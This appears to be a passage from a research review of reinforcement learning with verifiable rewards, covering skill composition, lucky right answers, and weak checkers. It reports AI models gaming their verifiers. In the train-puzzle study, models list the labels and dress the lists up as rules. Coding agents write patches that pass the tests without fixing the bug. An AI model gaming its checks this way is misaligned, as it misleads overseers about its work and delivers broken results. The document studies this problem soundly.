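Other experiments also found that practising skills separately is usually not enough for a model to combine them. In *OMEGA* (2025), models often scored more than 69% on individual maths skills after reinforcement learning but failed almost all problems that needed two of those skills together. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on combined tasks also improved the separate skills, while training on separate skills helped much less with combined tasks.

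Reinforcement learning is more reliable at helping a model build longer chains of skills it can already combine than at teaching it to combine them in the first place. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of maths problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. Adding these pairs to training raised accuracy on chains of three problems from 40.3% to 69.4% for a 4-billion-parameter model, and from 58.5% to 78.4% for a 30-billion-parameter model. In *Select and Improve* (2026), reinforcement learning improved performance on chains of three to five parts only if the model had seen two-part examples in fine-tuning. Without those examples, performance did not improve, even though the model knew the individual skills and trained on the longer chains.

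How skills are combined also matters. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, studied Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Their models learned balanced expressions such as (a + b) × (c − d) before deeply nested ones, and continued to struggle with forms such as a − (b × (c + d)). *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) trained models to write programs that simulate moving objects. Accuracy rose from near zero to 60–70% on new combinations of familiar features, but stayed near zero on problems that needed a different kind of solution.

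### When the steps are known but the solution never appears

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, distinguishes whether a starting model can carry out each step from whether it ever produces a complete solution. The experiment used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and drops any carry. Applying F to 48213 gives 82134, and applying G to that gives 12134. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both F and G.

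Qu prepared several versions of three small models and trained them all with the same reinforcement learning. These are their single-attempt success rates before and after training, with the rates after training averaged over three runs.

| Training before reinforcement learning | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% | 0% → 0% |
| F, then 300 combined examples | 0.3% → 17.2% | 0.1% → 23.4% | 0.5% → 39.9% |
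| F and G separately | 0% → 0% | 0% → 47.6% | 0% → 0% |
| F and G, then 100 combined examples | 6.4% → 45.2% | 54.8% → 97.9% | 4.6% → 31.1% |
| F and G, then 300 combined examples | 75.1% → 98.8% | 96.0% → 98.9% | 19.2% → 86.8% |

After separate training on F and G, all three models carried out each operation almost perfectly, but none solved a single test problem in 64 attempts. Reinforcement learning helped only Gemma. Qu later found that Gemma had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts. Those rare successes were apparently enough to start learning.

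Unexpectedly, the models trained on F and then 300 combined examples almost always failed when asked to apply G alone, even though they used it correctly in some complete solutions. A test of separate skills can therefore miss a skill that the model can use in a complete solution. Qu acknowledges that the experiment does not show that measuring the separate skills improves on predictions made from complete solutions.

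Yuan and colleagues may have succeeded where *Select and Improve* reported failures because their model occasionally combined the skills by accident before training. The two experiments used different tasks and models, so this is only a possible explanation.

### Building a shorter method

Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026), in *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, looked for new methods in a setting where they could check every step. They trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings with fixed rules, such as replacing "ae" with "c" and "bc" with "a". They then used reinforcement learning to reward the model for reducing a long string to the right single letter within 256 tokens. On the harder problems, applying one rule at a time took too many tokens.

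On the two hardest levels, the starting model solved none of the 32 test problems in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had begun to merge several rules into one step, for example by replacing "bae" directly with "a". Its earlier training had included no merged steps, and the model later reused many of those it found.

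Training only on the model's own correct rollouts improved it faster than GRPO at first but then levelled off. Abdulsalam and colleagues attribute this to how each method treats incorrect rollouts. Suppose four of eight rollouts are correct, and an invalid step appears in two of the correct ones and all four incorrect ones. GRPO gives each correct rollout a weight of +1 and each incorrect one −1, so the step's total weight is 2 − 4 = −2 and it becomes less common. Training only on the correct rollouts reinforces the step, because two of them contain it.

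They found a similar effect in Qwen3-4B when it simplified logic circuits. At four levels where the one-step method exceeded the limit, the trained model solved 27, 20, 6 and 4 of 40 problems within 16 attempts, while the starting model rarely solved any within 1,024. On seven of nine circuits, the trained model also correctly used one type of merged step that its training had never required.

These results are strong evidence against the view that RLVR only selects complete solutions that the model already writes. But the problems were hard because of the token limit, and the model already knew rules that would solve them with more tokens. RLVR taught it a shorter way to apply those rules. Learning this also depended on the model's earlier training. The model did not learn to merge steps reliably when that training contained about as many reductions but fewer in a row.

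### Reinforcement learning before fine-tuning

The effect on pass@k may also depend on what happens before reinforcement learning. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026) trained a 1-billion-parameter model from scratch on 50 billion tokens and applied reinforcement learning to versions saved during training. Reinforcement learning on the version saved after only 4 billion tokens raised GSM8K accuracy from about 2% to about 18%. Some runs at this early stage failed, and these figures exclude them.

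Reinforcement learning raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when the researchers applied it directly to the saved versions. When they first fine-tuned the model on worked solutions to the same problems, reinforcement learning still raised pass@1 but slightly lowered pass@32. They suggest that fine-tuning had already supplied the solutions, so reinforcement learning only affected which of them the model produced.

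Bansal and colleagues conclude that the narrowing reported in earlier work arises only after fine-tuning. Yue and colleagues' results contradict this, because they found narrowing in maths experiments that applied reinforcement learning directly to models without a separate fine-tuning stage. One possible reason for the disagreement is that 32 attempts are too few to show the later crossover. Another is that the Qwen models may have seen many worked solutions in pre-training, which would have had a similar effect to fine-tuning.

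Direct reinforcement learning helped less on the harder MATH problems. Making the model four times as large raised its starting score but not the amount it gained from reinforcement learning. Adding 10 billion tokens of mostly mathematical text to pre-training increased that gain substantially without changing the model's size.

Most of the models in these experiments are small open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and Bansal and colleagues do not settle whether their findings hold for the largest models. The results therefore do not establish a limit for the systems that solved previously unsolved mathematical problems in 2026.

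## Right final answers reached by a wrong method

GRPO gives every correct rollout in a group the same weight, whether the model derived the answer, guessed it or made two mistakes that cancelled out. Training can favour a sound method over an unsound one only on prompts where the unsound one fails, so the outcome depends on how many such prompts the dataset contains.

Suppose the task is to find the length of the longest increasing subsequence in a column of numbers, which is the longest selection, kept in the original order, in which each number is larger than the one before. For 797, 476, 335, 452, 606 the answer is 3, from 335, 452 and 606. The shortcut of counting the longest unbroken rise also gives 3. For 335, 797, 452, 606 the answer is still 3, but the shortcut gives 2 because 797 interrupts the rise.

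The shortcut fails whenever the longest selection has to skip a row. Of the 120 possible orders of five different numbers, it gives the right length for 84, or 70%. It would rarely be right on lists of 16. A model that learned it from five-row lists would also score about 70% on new five-row lists, so the generalisation gap would be close to zero.

### Scheduling and rising numbers

Alam and Rastogi (2025), in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR*, trained a model on this task and on activity scheduling, where the goal is to pick as many activities as possible without any overlap. The standard method for scheduling is to sort the activities by finishing time and take each one that starts after the last chosen one has ended. One of their examples has five activities, listed here by finishing time with the method's decision on each:

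| Activity | Time | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 04:48 to 06:14 | take |
| 1 | 06:09 to 07:24 | reject, starts before activity 5 ends |
| 2 | 07:13 to 08:23 | take |
| 3 | 07:29 to 09:28 | reject, starts before activity 2 ends |
| 4 | 08:24 to 10:18 | take |

The final answer is 3 and the sequence is 5, 2, 4.

Alam and Rastogi generated 2,000 problems for each task, with 5 to 16 rows, and tested the model on lengths that were absent from training. They kept only problems with a single best sequence. This let them check the sequence as well as the number, and a model is much less likely to get a whole sequence right by luck. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and compared five rewards:

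- **Answer only:** 1 if the number is right.
- **Answer and format (subsequences only):** 0.9 for the right number and 0.1 for the required layout.
- **Exact sequence:** 1 if the whole sequence is right.
- **Partial sequence:** the share of the stored sequence that the output matches before its first mistake, minus 0.1 if the output has the wrong length. If the stored sequence is 5, 2, 4, then 5, 2, 3 earns 0.67 and 5, 2 earns 0.57.
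- **Sorting (scheduling only):** 1 if the model lists all the activities in order of finishing time.

The table gives the share of test problems for which the model's most common output in 256 samples was right.

| Reward | Scheduling, number | Scheduling, sequence | Subsequence, number | Subsequence, sequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 24% | 0.4% | not given | not given |
| Answer only | 68% | 34% | 58% | 8% |
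| Exact sequence | 74% | 72% | 63% | 42% |
| Partial sequence | 75% | 71% | 70% | 40% |

On scheduling, the answer-only reward also improved the sequences, although it did not depend on them. On subsequences, the model trained with this reward gave many right numbers but few right sequences. Within a few updates, it also stopped writing out its reasoning and gave only short answers. The format bonus prevented this, but then nearly every response contained Python code that the model did not work through, and the scores ended up similar.

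The 8% may partly reflect neglect, since the answer-only reward did not depend on whether the model listed the rows carefully. But a model that gets the length right without any written work is probably estimating it from the list's overall pattern. Alam and Rastogi tested this more directly by predicting the model's answers from simple features of each list, such as its longest unbroken run of increasing values. These features explained none of the variation in the untrained model's answers and 74% of it after answer-only training.

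They read this as a sign of heuristics, but it is weak evidence. The features included close approximations to the true length, so they would also predict the answers of a model that solved every problem properly. The features explained even more of the variation, 78% and 84%, for the two models trained on sequences.

In scheduling, models trained on sequences usually began by listing the activities in what they presented as sorted order, but only about 2% of these lists were correct. This shows that the method the models wrote down was not the one producing their answers. It doesn't prove that they lacked a valid method, because a model can schedule correctly without a full sort by repeatedly looking for the next activity to finish.

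Rewarding only the sorting step led the model to submit the sorted list as its schedule, and its accuracy fell to almost zero. Switching to the answer-only reward after 10 updates restored its accuracy, but after 30 updates the model could no longer improve, even on its training problems.

### Programs that were right by accident

Researchers had met this problem earlier in question answering over tables, where a model translates a question into a short program and earns a reward if the program returns the stored answer. *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards* (Agarwal, Liang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example "Which nation won the most silver medal?" with a table in which the answer is the USA. A program that finds the row with the most silver medals returns "USA", but so do programs that find the row with the most gold medals or the top rank. All three earn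 a reward of 1, but the last two will fail on a table where the country with the most silver medals is neither first in gold medals nor top-ranked.

Agarwal and colleagues measured the harm from accidental successes in simple mazes. An agent received written directions and earned a reward of 1 for reaching the goal, even if its route ignored the directions. They trained one agent only on stored routes that followed the directions, and another on a mixture that included accidental successes. Both solved nearly all of their training mazes. On 300 new mazes, the agent trained only on routes that followed the directions succeeded in 92.6%, compared with 69.8% for the agent trained on the mixture.

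Their remedy, Meta Reward Learning, was to learn an extra reward that ranks the successful programs. For a question x and a program y, with r(x, y) as the usual reward of 1 or 0, the new reward is

(w · f(x, y)) × r(x, y),

where f lists features of the program, such as its length and how many of its terms match the question, and w holds their weights. Training updates the policy with this reward, measures how well the updated policy does on held-out questions, and adjusts w to improve that result. The method assumes that accidental programs generalise badly, so it needs held-out questions on which they fail. The learned weights favoured short programs with many matching terms.

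Agarwal and colleagues report that accuracy rose 1.2 points on WikiTableQuestions, from 42.9% to 44.1%, and 2.4 points on WikiSQL, from 72.4% to 74.8%. A wider search for successful programs added 0.4 and 1.8 of those points by itself, so the learned reward accounts for only 0.8 and 0.6. In the maze task, the learned reward raised success on new mazes to 74.5%, which closed about a fifth of the gap to the agent trained without accidental routes.

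### The argument that sound reasoning wins on average

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that answer rewards do favour sound reasoning, because it succeeds more often. Let α be the chance that a rollout with correct reasoning reaches the right answer, and β the same chance for a rollout with incorrect reasoning. Their premise is that α > β. If a share p of rollouts reason correctly, the average reward is μ = pα + (1 − p)β, and in a large group the average GRPO weights are

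- (1 − p)(α − β)/σ for correct reasoning,
- −p(α − β)/σ for incorrect reasoning.

Suppose a model reasons correctly in a fraction p = 0.2 of its rollouts, and reaches the right final answer with probability α = 0.9 when its reasoning is correct and β = 0.3 when it is incorrect. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong answer earns 0, the average reward is 0.42 and the standard deviation σ is 0.49. Each rollout is weighted by its reward minus the average, divided by σ. Correct reasoning then gets an average weight of +0.97 and incorrect reasoning −0.24, even though 57% of the rewarded rollouts contain incorrect reasoning. The first weight is positive and the second negative whenever correct reasoning is more likely to reach the right answer (α > β).

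The premise is easy to satisfy, because Wen and colleagues count reasoning as correct only if it is accurate and complete, and such reasoning nearly always ends in the right answer. But a model can choose a method and still make mistakes in carrying it out. Suppose it tries the full method for increasing subsequences on half of its rollouts and makes a mistake that leads to a wrong answer in half of those, while the shortcut works on 70% of the lists. Flawless solutions still get a positive weight, so the premise holds. But the full method's average reward is 0.5 and the shortcut's is 0.7, so training also pushes the model toward choosing the shortcut. This reverses only when the full method succeeds more than 70% of the time.

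The argument also fails when a shortcut always works on the training prompts. In the medal table, α and β are both 1, so all three programs earn the same reward. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that a model's existing biases can produce right answers by coincidence, and that training may then reinforce incorrect reasoning. Their theorem covers only the training prompts.

To test the argument, they introduced CoT-Pass@K, where CoT stands for chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. It uses the pass@k formula but counts a sample as a success only if both its answer and its reasoning are correct. In the earlier example of eight rollouts with two right answers, pass@4 was 0.79. If only one of those two answers has correct reasoning, CoT-Pass@4 is 1 − 35/70 = 0.50. A smaller language model judged each solution three times.

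Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024 and 2025, the starting model caught up on ordinary pass@k, as starting models did in the experiments on whether training adds new abilities. But the trained model stayed ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024. Its lead was less clear on MATH-500 and another competition set, and it showed no improvement on Minerva.

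One AIME problem involves a rhombus whose corners lie on a hyperbola. The starting model wrongly assumed the rhombus was a square, placed the point where its diagonals cross on the curve, and still got the right answer, 480.

### Whether the judge checks the reasoning

CoT-Pass@K depends on a judge that can find faults in a solution whose answer is right. Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo (2026), in *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?*, tested whether judges can do this by damaging 720 correct solutions. In one version, they changed a number in the middle of the reasoning and left the answer alone. The judge that Wen and colleagues had used approved 90% of the original solutions and 92% of the damaged ones. One larger judge approved 93% of both sets, and another approved 98% of both. Approval rates also changed little when they deleted the last quarter of the reasoning and put the answer back.

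A judge might reasonably accept a solution with one wrong number that later steps don't use, but accepting one with a quarter of the derivation missing is harder to justify. These edits are still subtler than treating a rhombus as a square, and the judges may catch cruder mistakes more often. Pass@k and CoT-Pass@k differed by an average of 19.7 points for the Qwen2.5 generation of models and 4.1 points for newer ones. The newer models may reason better, or their mistakes may be harder for a judge to find. CoT-Pass@k can't distinguish these explanations, so the lead that Wen and colleagues found is suggestive but not conclusive.

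Results on how reasoning changes during training also differ. Wen and colleagues found that the share of correct answers with sound reasoning rose steadily from the first steps, though many answers to easy training questions still had flawed reasoning after the model had learned to answer those questions correctly almost every time. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *FAPO* that flawed reasoning appeared in about 30% of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's correct rollouts throughout training. Sound solutions can become more common even if this share stays constant. If accuracy rises from 40% to 80% while 30% of correct answers remain flawed, sound solutions rise from 28% to 56% of all rollouts, and correct answers with flawed reasoning rise from 12% to 24%.

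In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning. They cut the reasoning short at successive points and measured how much the model's probability of giving its final answer changed. Across 40 tasks, training with answer rewards generally raised accuracy, but on 19 of them the answer came to depend less on the reasoning. On 17 tasks, it became harder for a second model to work out the answer from the reasoning alone.

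Where both measures ended up low, training the model to answer immediately worked about as well as training it to reason first. A model may still compute such answers by a valid method inside its layers. But its written reasoning is then weak evidence of how it got the answer, which is a problem for CoT-Pass@K even with a perfect judge.

### Easy problems and rewards for steps

In some tasks, answer rewards do lead to the intended method. In *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason*, Ran-Milo, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied a task with two separate chains of linked points, where the model must find the end of the chain that contains a given starting point. They proved that a simplified one-layer model learns to follow the links one by one if enough training problems start near the end of a chain, where one good step can settle the answer. If every problem starts far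 from the end, one good step hardly changes the chance of success, and the model stays almost unchanged even after exponentially long training.

They found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on systems of arithmetic equations. Training only on problems at the hardest level gave 52.9% accuracy at that level, while an even mixture of easy and hard problems gave 96.2%. On a version with a single chain of equations, a language model classified 98 of 100 correct solutions as tracing the chain back and then calculating forward.

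Easy problems did not have the same effect in Alam and Rastogi's subsequence task, even though it included lists as short as five rows. This may be because the two tasks allow different shortcuts. Ran-Milo and colleagues proved, under standard assumptions, that a model of fixed depth cannot reliably solve the chain task in one step. In the subsequence task, the shortcut of counting the longest unbroken rise works best on short lists, so adding more of them would reward it more often.

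Another option is to reward the reasoning directly. *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (Mang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines a model trained on answers, some of whose solutions jumped to the right result without deriving it. For 83% of the problems with such jumps, the right answer was among the model's 64 most likely guesses when it had to answer without reasoning, compared with 63% for problems with other kinds of flawed solution. Mang, Chen and colleagues suspect that the model had memorised many of these answers.

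Training with a reward based on a marking scheme for each problem raised the share of AIME 2024 problems with at least one verified solution in 1,024 attempts from 26.7% to 62.6%. Most of this gain came from reaching right final answers on more problems, because the gap between the ordinary and verified scores shrank by only 9.9 points, from 31.2 to 21.3.

Ding and colleagues found that penalising flawed solutions slowed early progress but led to better final results, so rewarding lucky answers may help a model that can't yet produce sound solutions. *VeriGate* (2026) points out that a policy can also learn to exploit rewards for reasoning, because the models that score individual steps are themselves learned and can be biased. *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore uses step scores only to rank wrong solutions, so that fluent but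 incorrect reasoning does not gain an advantage overall.

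## Rules and programs judged only on the examples given

A checker can grade a number by comparing it with the stored answer. To grade a rule or a program, the checker has to try it on test cases, and the answer key contains only a limited number of them.

Suppose the task is to find the function behind three examples: 1 gives 1, 2 gives 4 and 3 gives 9. Squaring fits them, but so does

f(x) = x² + c(x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)

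for any number c, because the added term is zero at 1, 2 and 3. At x = 4 this formula gives 16 + 6c, which can be anything. A fourth example would fix c, but then one could add a term that is zero at all four points. No finite list of examples leaves only one rule, and a checker with these three examples gives every function in the family the same reward.

### Priors and further examples

Most people would choose squaring because it is simpler. A preference that exists before any examples is called a prior. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* (Chan and Cotterell, 2026) uses a language model as the prior, since it gives some programs a higher probability than others. Each example removes the programs that contradict it, and the remaining probabilities are scaled up to sum to one. If squaring starts at 0.30 and the version with c = 1 starts at 0.05, squaring stays six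 times as likely however many examples both fit. Only an input for which their outputs differ can separate them, such as 4, where squaring gives 16 and the other program gives 22.

Chan and Cotterell therefore let the learner choose its examples. Their algorithm draws a sample of inputs and groups together the programs that agree on all of them. It then repeatedly asks for the correct output on the input that it expects to be most informative, and stops when one group has more than half of the probability. If the most likely answer to a question has probability q, the answer is guaranteed to carry at least −log₂ q bits. When every question guarantees at least γ bits, the number of questions is at most

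⌊(1/γ) × log₂(1/(2p))⌋ + 1,

where p is the starting probability of the group that contains the right program, and is at most one half. For p = 1/1,000 and one bit per question, that makes 9 questions. At half a bit per question it makes 18.

Random examples are an inefficient way to expose rare errors. A program that is wrong on 1% of inputs has a 37% chance of passing 100 random examples, and it takes 299 examples to bring that chance below 5%.

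The bound limits the number of questions but does not guarantee the right program. The algorithm returns a wrong program if a wrong group started with a higher probability than the right one and fits every answer received. This was common on CodeARC, a benchmark of 1,114 Python functions to recover from examples, because the language models gave too much probability to the programs they ranked highest. Starting with ten examples, Qwen2.5-32B still reached 41.5% accuracy when the algorithm chose the questions, compared with 29.9% when the model chose its own. Ministral-8B's accuracy fell from 26.4% to 22.6%.

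In RLVR, the policy's tendencies work like a prior, but the examples in the answer key usually stay fixed. If the policy tends to produce a wrong program that fits all of them, the reward cannot correct it. Training can even create this tendency when the wrong program is easier to find than the right one.

### Listing the trains instead of finding the rule

Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, found models doing this on puzzles about trains. Each puzzle describes some trains and their cars, labels each train eastbound or westbound, and asks for a short logical rule that separates the two groups. In the paper's smallest example, train0 has a red car and goes east, and train1 has a blue car and goes west. The intended output is

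`eastbound(T) :- has_car(T,C), car_color(C,red).`

This means that a train T is eastbound if it has a car C and that car is red. The shortcut is

`eastbound(train0). westbound(train1).`

The second output repeats the labels from the question. A checker that tests only whether an output labels each listed train correctly accepts both, although the second would be useless for a third train.

To tell them apart, Helff and colleagues rename every train and car in the puzzle, keep the colours and other properties, and check the same output again without asking the model for a new one.

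| Output | Original puzzle | After train0 becomes t1 and train1 becomes t2 |
|---|---|---|
| Rule about red cars | Passes | Passes, because t1 has a red car |
| List of labels | Passes | Fails, because it never mentions t1 |

They count an output as a shortcut if it passes the first check and fails the second. This test catches only outputs that depend on names. A rule that described every car of each eastbound train in full detail could pass both checks and still fail on new trains.

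Each model attempted 1,000 puzzles, spread over 20 levels of difficulty.

| Model | Shortcuts, levels 1–10 | Shortcuts, levels 11–20 | Puzzles solved with a real rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Nano | 37 | 331 | 47% |
| GPT-5 Mini, high effort | 1 | 82 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Mini, medium effort | 0 | 32 | 68% |
| GPT-5 Mini, low effort | 0 | 0 | 55% |
| GPT-5 | 0 | 4 | 82% |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | 3 | 10 | 39% |
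| OLMo 3, 7B and 32B | 0 | 0 | 12% and 45% |
| Ministral 3, three sizes | 0 | 0 | 34% to 47% |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and three other chat models | 0 | 0 | 28% to 60% |

Helff and colleagues report totals of 40 shortcuts in levels 1–10 and 458 in levels 11–20 in their text, but the rows of their table add up to 41 and 459. For GPT-5 Mini, the text gives counts of 0, 32 and 84 at low, medium and high reasoning effort, but the table gives 83 at high effort.

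Shortcuts were most common where models struggled to find a real rule. In the hardest quarter of the puzzles, GPT-5 Nano found a real rule only 3% of the time and gave a shortcut for 184 of 250 puzzles. A checker that looks only at the labels gives full reward to a list and none to a failed attempt at a rule. However, GPT-5 Nano produced almost three quarters of all the shortcuts, so the totals mostly reflect the behavior of one small model.

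Helff and colleagues conclude that shortcuts are specific to models trained with RLVR, since none of the others produced any. The comparison can't establish this, because the models differ in many other ways and OpenAI has not published how it trained its own. The pattern is also less consistent in the group's later *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard*, where 30 of the 56 entries have no shortcuts, including reasoning models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and GLM-4.7. More effort doesn't always produce more shortcuts. GPT-5 Nano produced 70, 368 and 325 at low, medium and high effort, and the open model GPT-OSS 120B produced 4, 57 and 11.

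Some shortcuts looked like rules. For example, GPT-5 wrote that a train is eastbound if it has the car named car0_1, or another named car, and so on down a list. Helff and colleagues suggest that training pressure may have taught models to hide what they are doing. A simpler explanation is that the task required a rule, so a model without one wrote its list as a rule.

A controlled training experiment gives better evidence about the cause. Helff and colleagues trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model on these puzzles for about 500 steps, with the same settings and a maximum reward of 10. The checker used the original names to train one copy and the renamed puzzle to train the other, and they measured both rewards throughout each run. In the run trained with the original names, the two rewards rose together until about step 250. The reward under the original names then kept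 rising while the reward under renaming levelled off, and they ended about 3.5 points apart. In the run trained with renaming, the gap stayed near zero.

The released 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model, trained with ordinary RLVR, gave no shortcuts on the 1,000 puzzles. So ordinary RLVR had not taught a model of this size to list trains, but rewarding it for labels alone did. The experiment used one run per checker on one type of puzzle, and Helff and colleagues leave open whether larger models or other kinds of reasoning would give the same result. They also couldn't inspect the reasoning of the closed GPT-5 models, so the counts cover what those models wrote but not how they arrived at it.

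### Patches that pass the tests

Rewarding a program for passing unit tests raises the same difficulty, because the tests are also a finite list of examples.

Researchers in automated program repair met this problem more than a decade ago. A repair tool starts with a faulty program and a set of tests, some of which fail. It searches for a change to the code, called a patch, that makes all the tests pass. The field calls a patch plausible if it passes the tests, and correct only if the program then does what it is meant to do. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examines 33 studies of how well passing the tests indicates that a patch is correct.

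In the search spaces of two early program-repair tools, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. Letting the tools try more kinds of change could make them find fewer correct repairs, because they could accept a wrong patch that passed before reaching a correct one. Of 1,988 passing patches later collected from another tool, only 83 (about 4%) were correct. Novice programmers also wrote patches that overfitted to the tests.

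People also find it hard to judge correctness. When 35 professional developers reviewed 189 patches, with five opinions on each, all five agreed on only 118.

Wu and colleagues describe a more recent experiment in which a language model kept revising code to satisfy a fixed set of tests. At first, 229 patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed tests that another system had generated, but 50 of those patches failed the benchmark's withheld tests. After revision, 251 passed the generated tests, and 64 of those failed the withheld ones. The number passing the generated tests rose by 22, but the number passing both sets rose by only 8. The model's parameters did not change in this experiment, but reinforcement learning puts the same kind of pressure on them.

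### How many accepted programs are wrong

Many of the tests used as rewards are weak. *HARDTESTGEN* (He, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports that 60% of programs that pass the tests in APPS, a collection of programming problems, are wrong.

The share of rewards that go to wrong programs depends on the model as well as the tests. Suppose the tests reject 90% of wrong programs and accept every right one. If a model is right 10% of the time, then out of 100 programs the tests accept 10 right ones and 9 wrong ones, so 47% of the rewards go to wrong programs. If the model is right 90% of the time, the same tests accept 90 right programs and 1 wrong one, so the share falls to about 1%.

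Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, measured how well public tests catch wrong programs written by Qwen3-4B before training. The tests for TACO, a set of difficult competition problems, rejected 87.9% of the model's wrong programs. Still, 64.5% of the programs they accepted were wrong, because the model seldom solved these problems. The tests for CodeContests, another set of competition problems, were only slightly stricter, but 20.7% of the programs they accepted were wrong. False positives are therefore a greater risk early in training and on hard problems.

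Coding agents, which edit whole software projects, have a similar problem. SWE-bench tests them on real bug reports. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) estimates that 11.0% of the patches that pass SWE-bench's tests are wrong. The estimate is extrapolated from a manual check of 77 suspicious patches, 22 of which were wrong. Wu and colleagues point out that another 51 remained uncertain. The estimate counts only the clear errors, so the true share could be considerably higher.

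*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) compared 873 patches from a coding agent's fine-tuning data with the reference fixes by running them side by side. All 873 had passed their tests, but 19.4% behaved differently from the reference on a case described in the bug report. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. A language model judged 6.9% of the 873 patches to be wrong fixes. When a second model also reviewed them, the figure was 6.4% if both models had to call a patch wrong and 10.5% if one was enough. No person labelled any of the patches. One wrong patch handled the exact path in the test as a special case, and another loaded only 400 of the 589 components it should have.

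Audits that count tasks give higher figures than audits that count patches. Rajan asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write patches that would pass the tests without fixing the bug. For 22.4% of 49 SWE-bench tasks, a patch that behaved differently from the reference passed the tests. With the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5, the figure was 57.8%. These task-level figures measure how often a determined search finds such a patch. The patches affect training only to the extent that the policy writes them too.

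### What better tests change in training

Adding random tests often isn't enough. He and colleagues describe a problem in which a program must add up the distances from every point in a tree of connected points to the root. A slow program walks each path separately. In a random tree of 100,000 points the paths are short, and the program needs roughly a million steps. If the points form a single chain, which a random test would almost never contain, it needs about five billion steps and runs out of time.

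The method of He and colleagues asks a language model to describe flawed solutions, work out which inputs would make them fail, and write a program that generates those inputs. The method then runs up to eight human-written solutions on each input to get the expected output, and keeps only outputs on which the solutions agree. They found that reinforcement learning gave better results with these tests than with weaker ones.

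An older method makes new tests by slightly changing existing test inputs. *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (2022) combined this with removing poorly tested problems, and cut the false positive rate of its dataset from 62% to 4%.

However, training on better tests doesn't always produce a better model. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct on the same 250 short Python exercises from MBPP. Zhang rewarded one copy using the original tests, about 3 per exercise, and the other using a separate set of about 105 per exercise. Zhang repeated the comparison with five random seeds and scored the models' answers to new problems using only the larger kind of test set.

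The copy with few tests earned 8.37 points more training reward. On new problems it ended 0.20 points behind, with a 90% interval from 0.42 points ahead to 0.74 behind. So the weak tests inflated the training reward but did not measurably harm what the model learned.

Some tests in the larger set are faulty, so a correct program can fail them. Zhang therefore audited all 2,821 false positives and found that about 48% were actually wrong programs. In most of the others, the larger test set was at fault, for example because it used invalid inputs or rejected a reasonable convention.

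Rewarding so much wrong code did little damage, possibly because the wrong programs shared no trick that training could strengthen. False positives received about 15% of the rewards throughout training, and the untrained model already made the same kinds of mistake. On one exercise that often produced false positives, all 55 wrong programs were different. Listing trains works on every puzzle of its type, while a bug that three tests miss on one exercise doesn't help on the next. This difference may explain why weak checking had such different effects in the two studies, though no experiment has tested it directly.

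Zhang's result also has a narrow scope. Both copies improved by less than three points on new problems, which left little room for better tests to make a difference. The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and trained for 400 steps.

Better tests did help in a larger experiment with coding agents. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that the tests for 5,351 of 17,861 training tasks gave full reward to a plausible wrong patch written from the bug report alone. When they strengthened the tests and changed nothing else, the model did better on held-out tasks, even though it appeared to master fewer of the training tasks. A stricter checker gives the same policy a lower score, so training rewards from different answer keys are not comparable.

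The best run raised Qwen3.5-4B from 47.4% to 65.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people had checked. An earlier run on unfiltered tasks reached 62.0%, so most of the gain didn't depend on better tests. The two runs also used different collections of tasks, so the three-point difference between them is only a rough estimate of how much the cleaner data helped.

Differences between good test sets may be smaller still. In *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026), three existing ways of generating tests led to results within about one point of each other on each of four measures. The paper's own method builds tests from faulty programs to expose more errors.

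Stricter tests can also reject correct programs, the false negatives described earlier. Rajan asked a language model to write tests that would block patches known to be wrong, and the reference fix failed 61.9% of them. But in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026), removing generated tests that rejected known correct solutions also let some incorrect solutions pass again.

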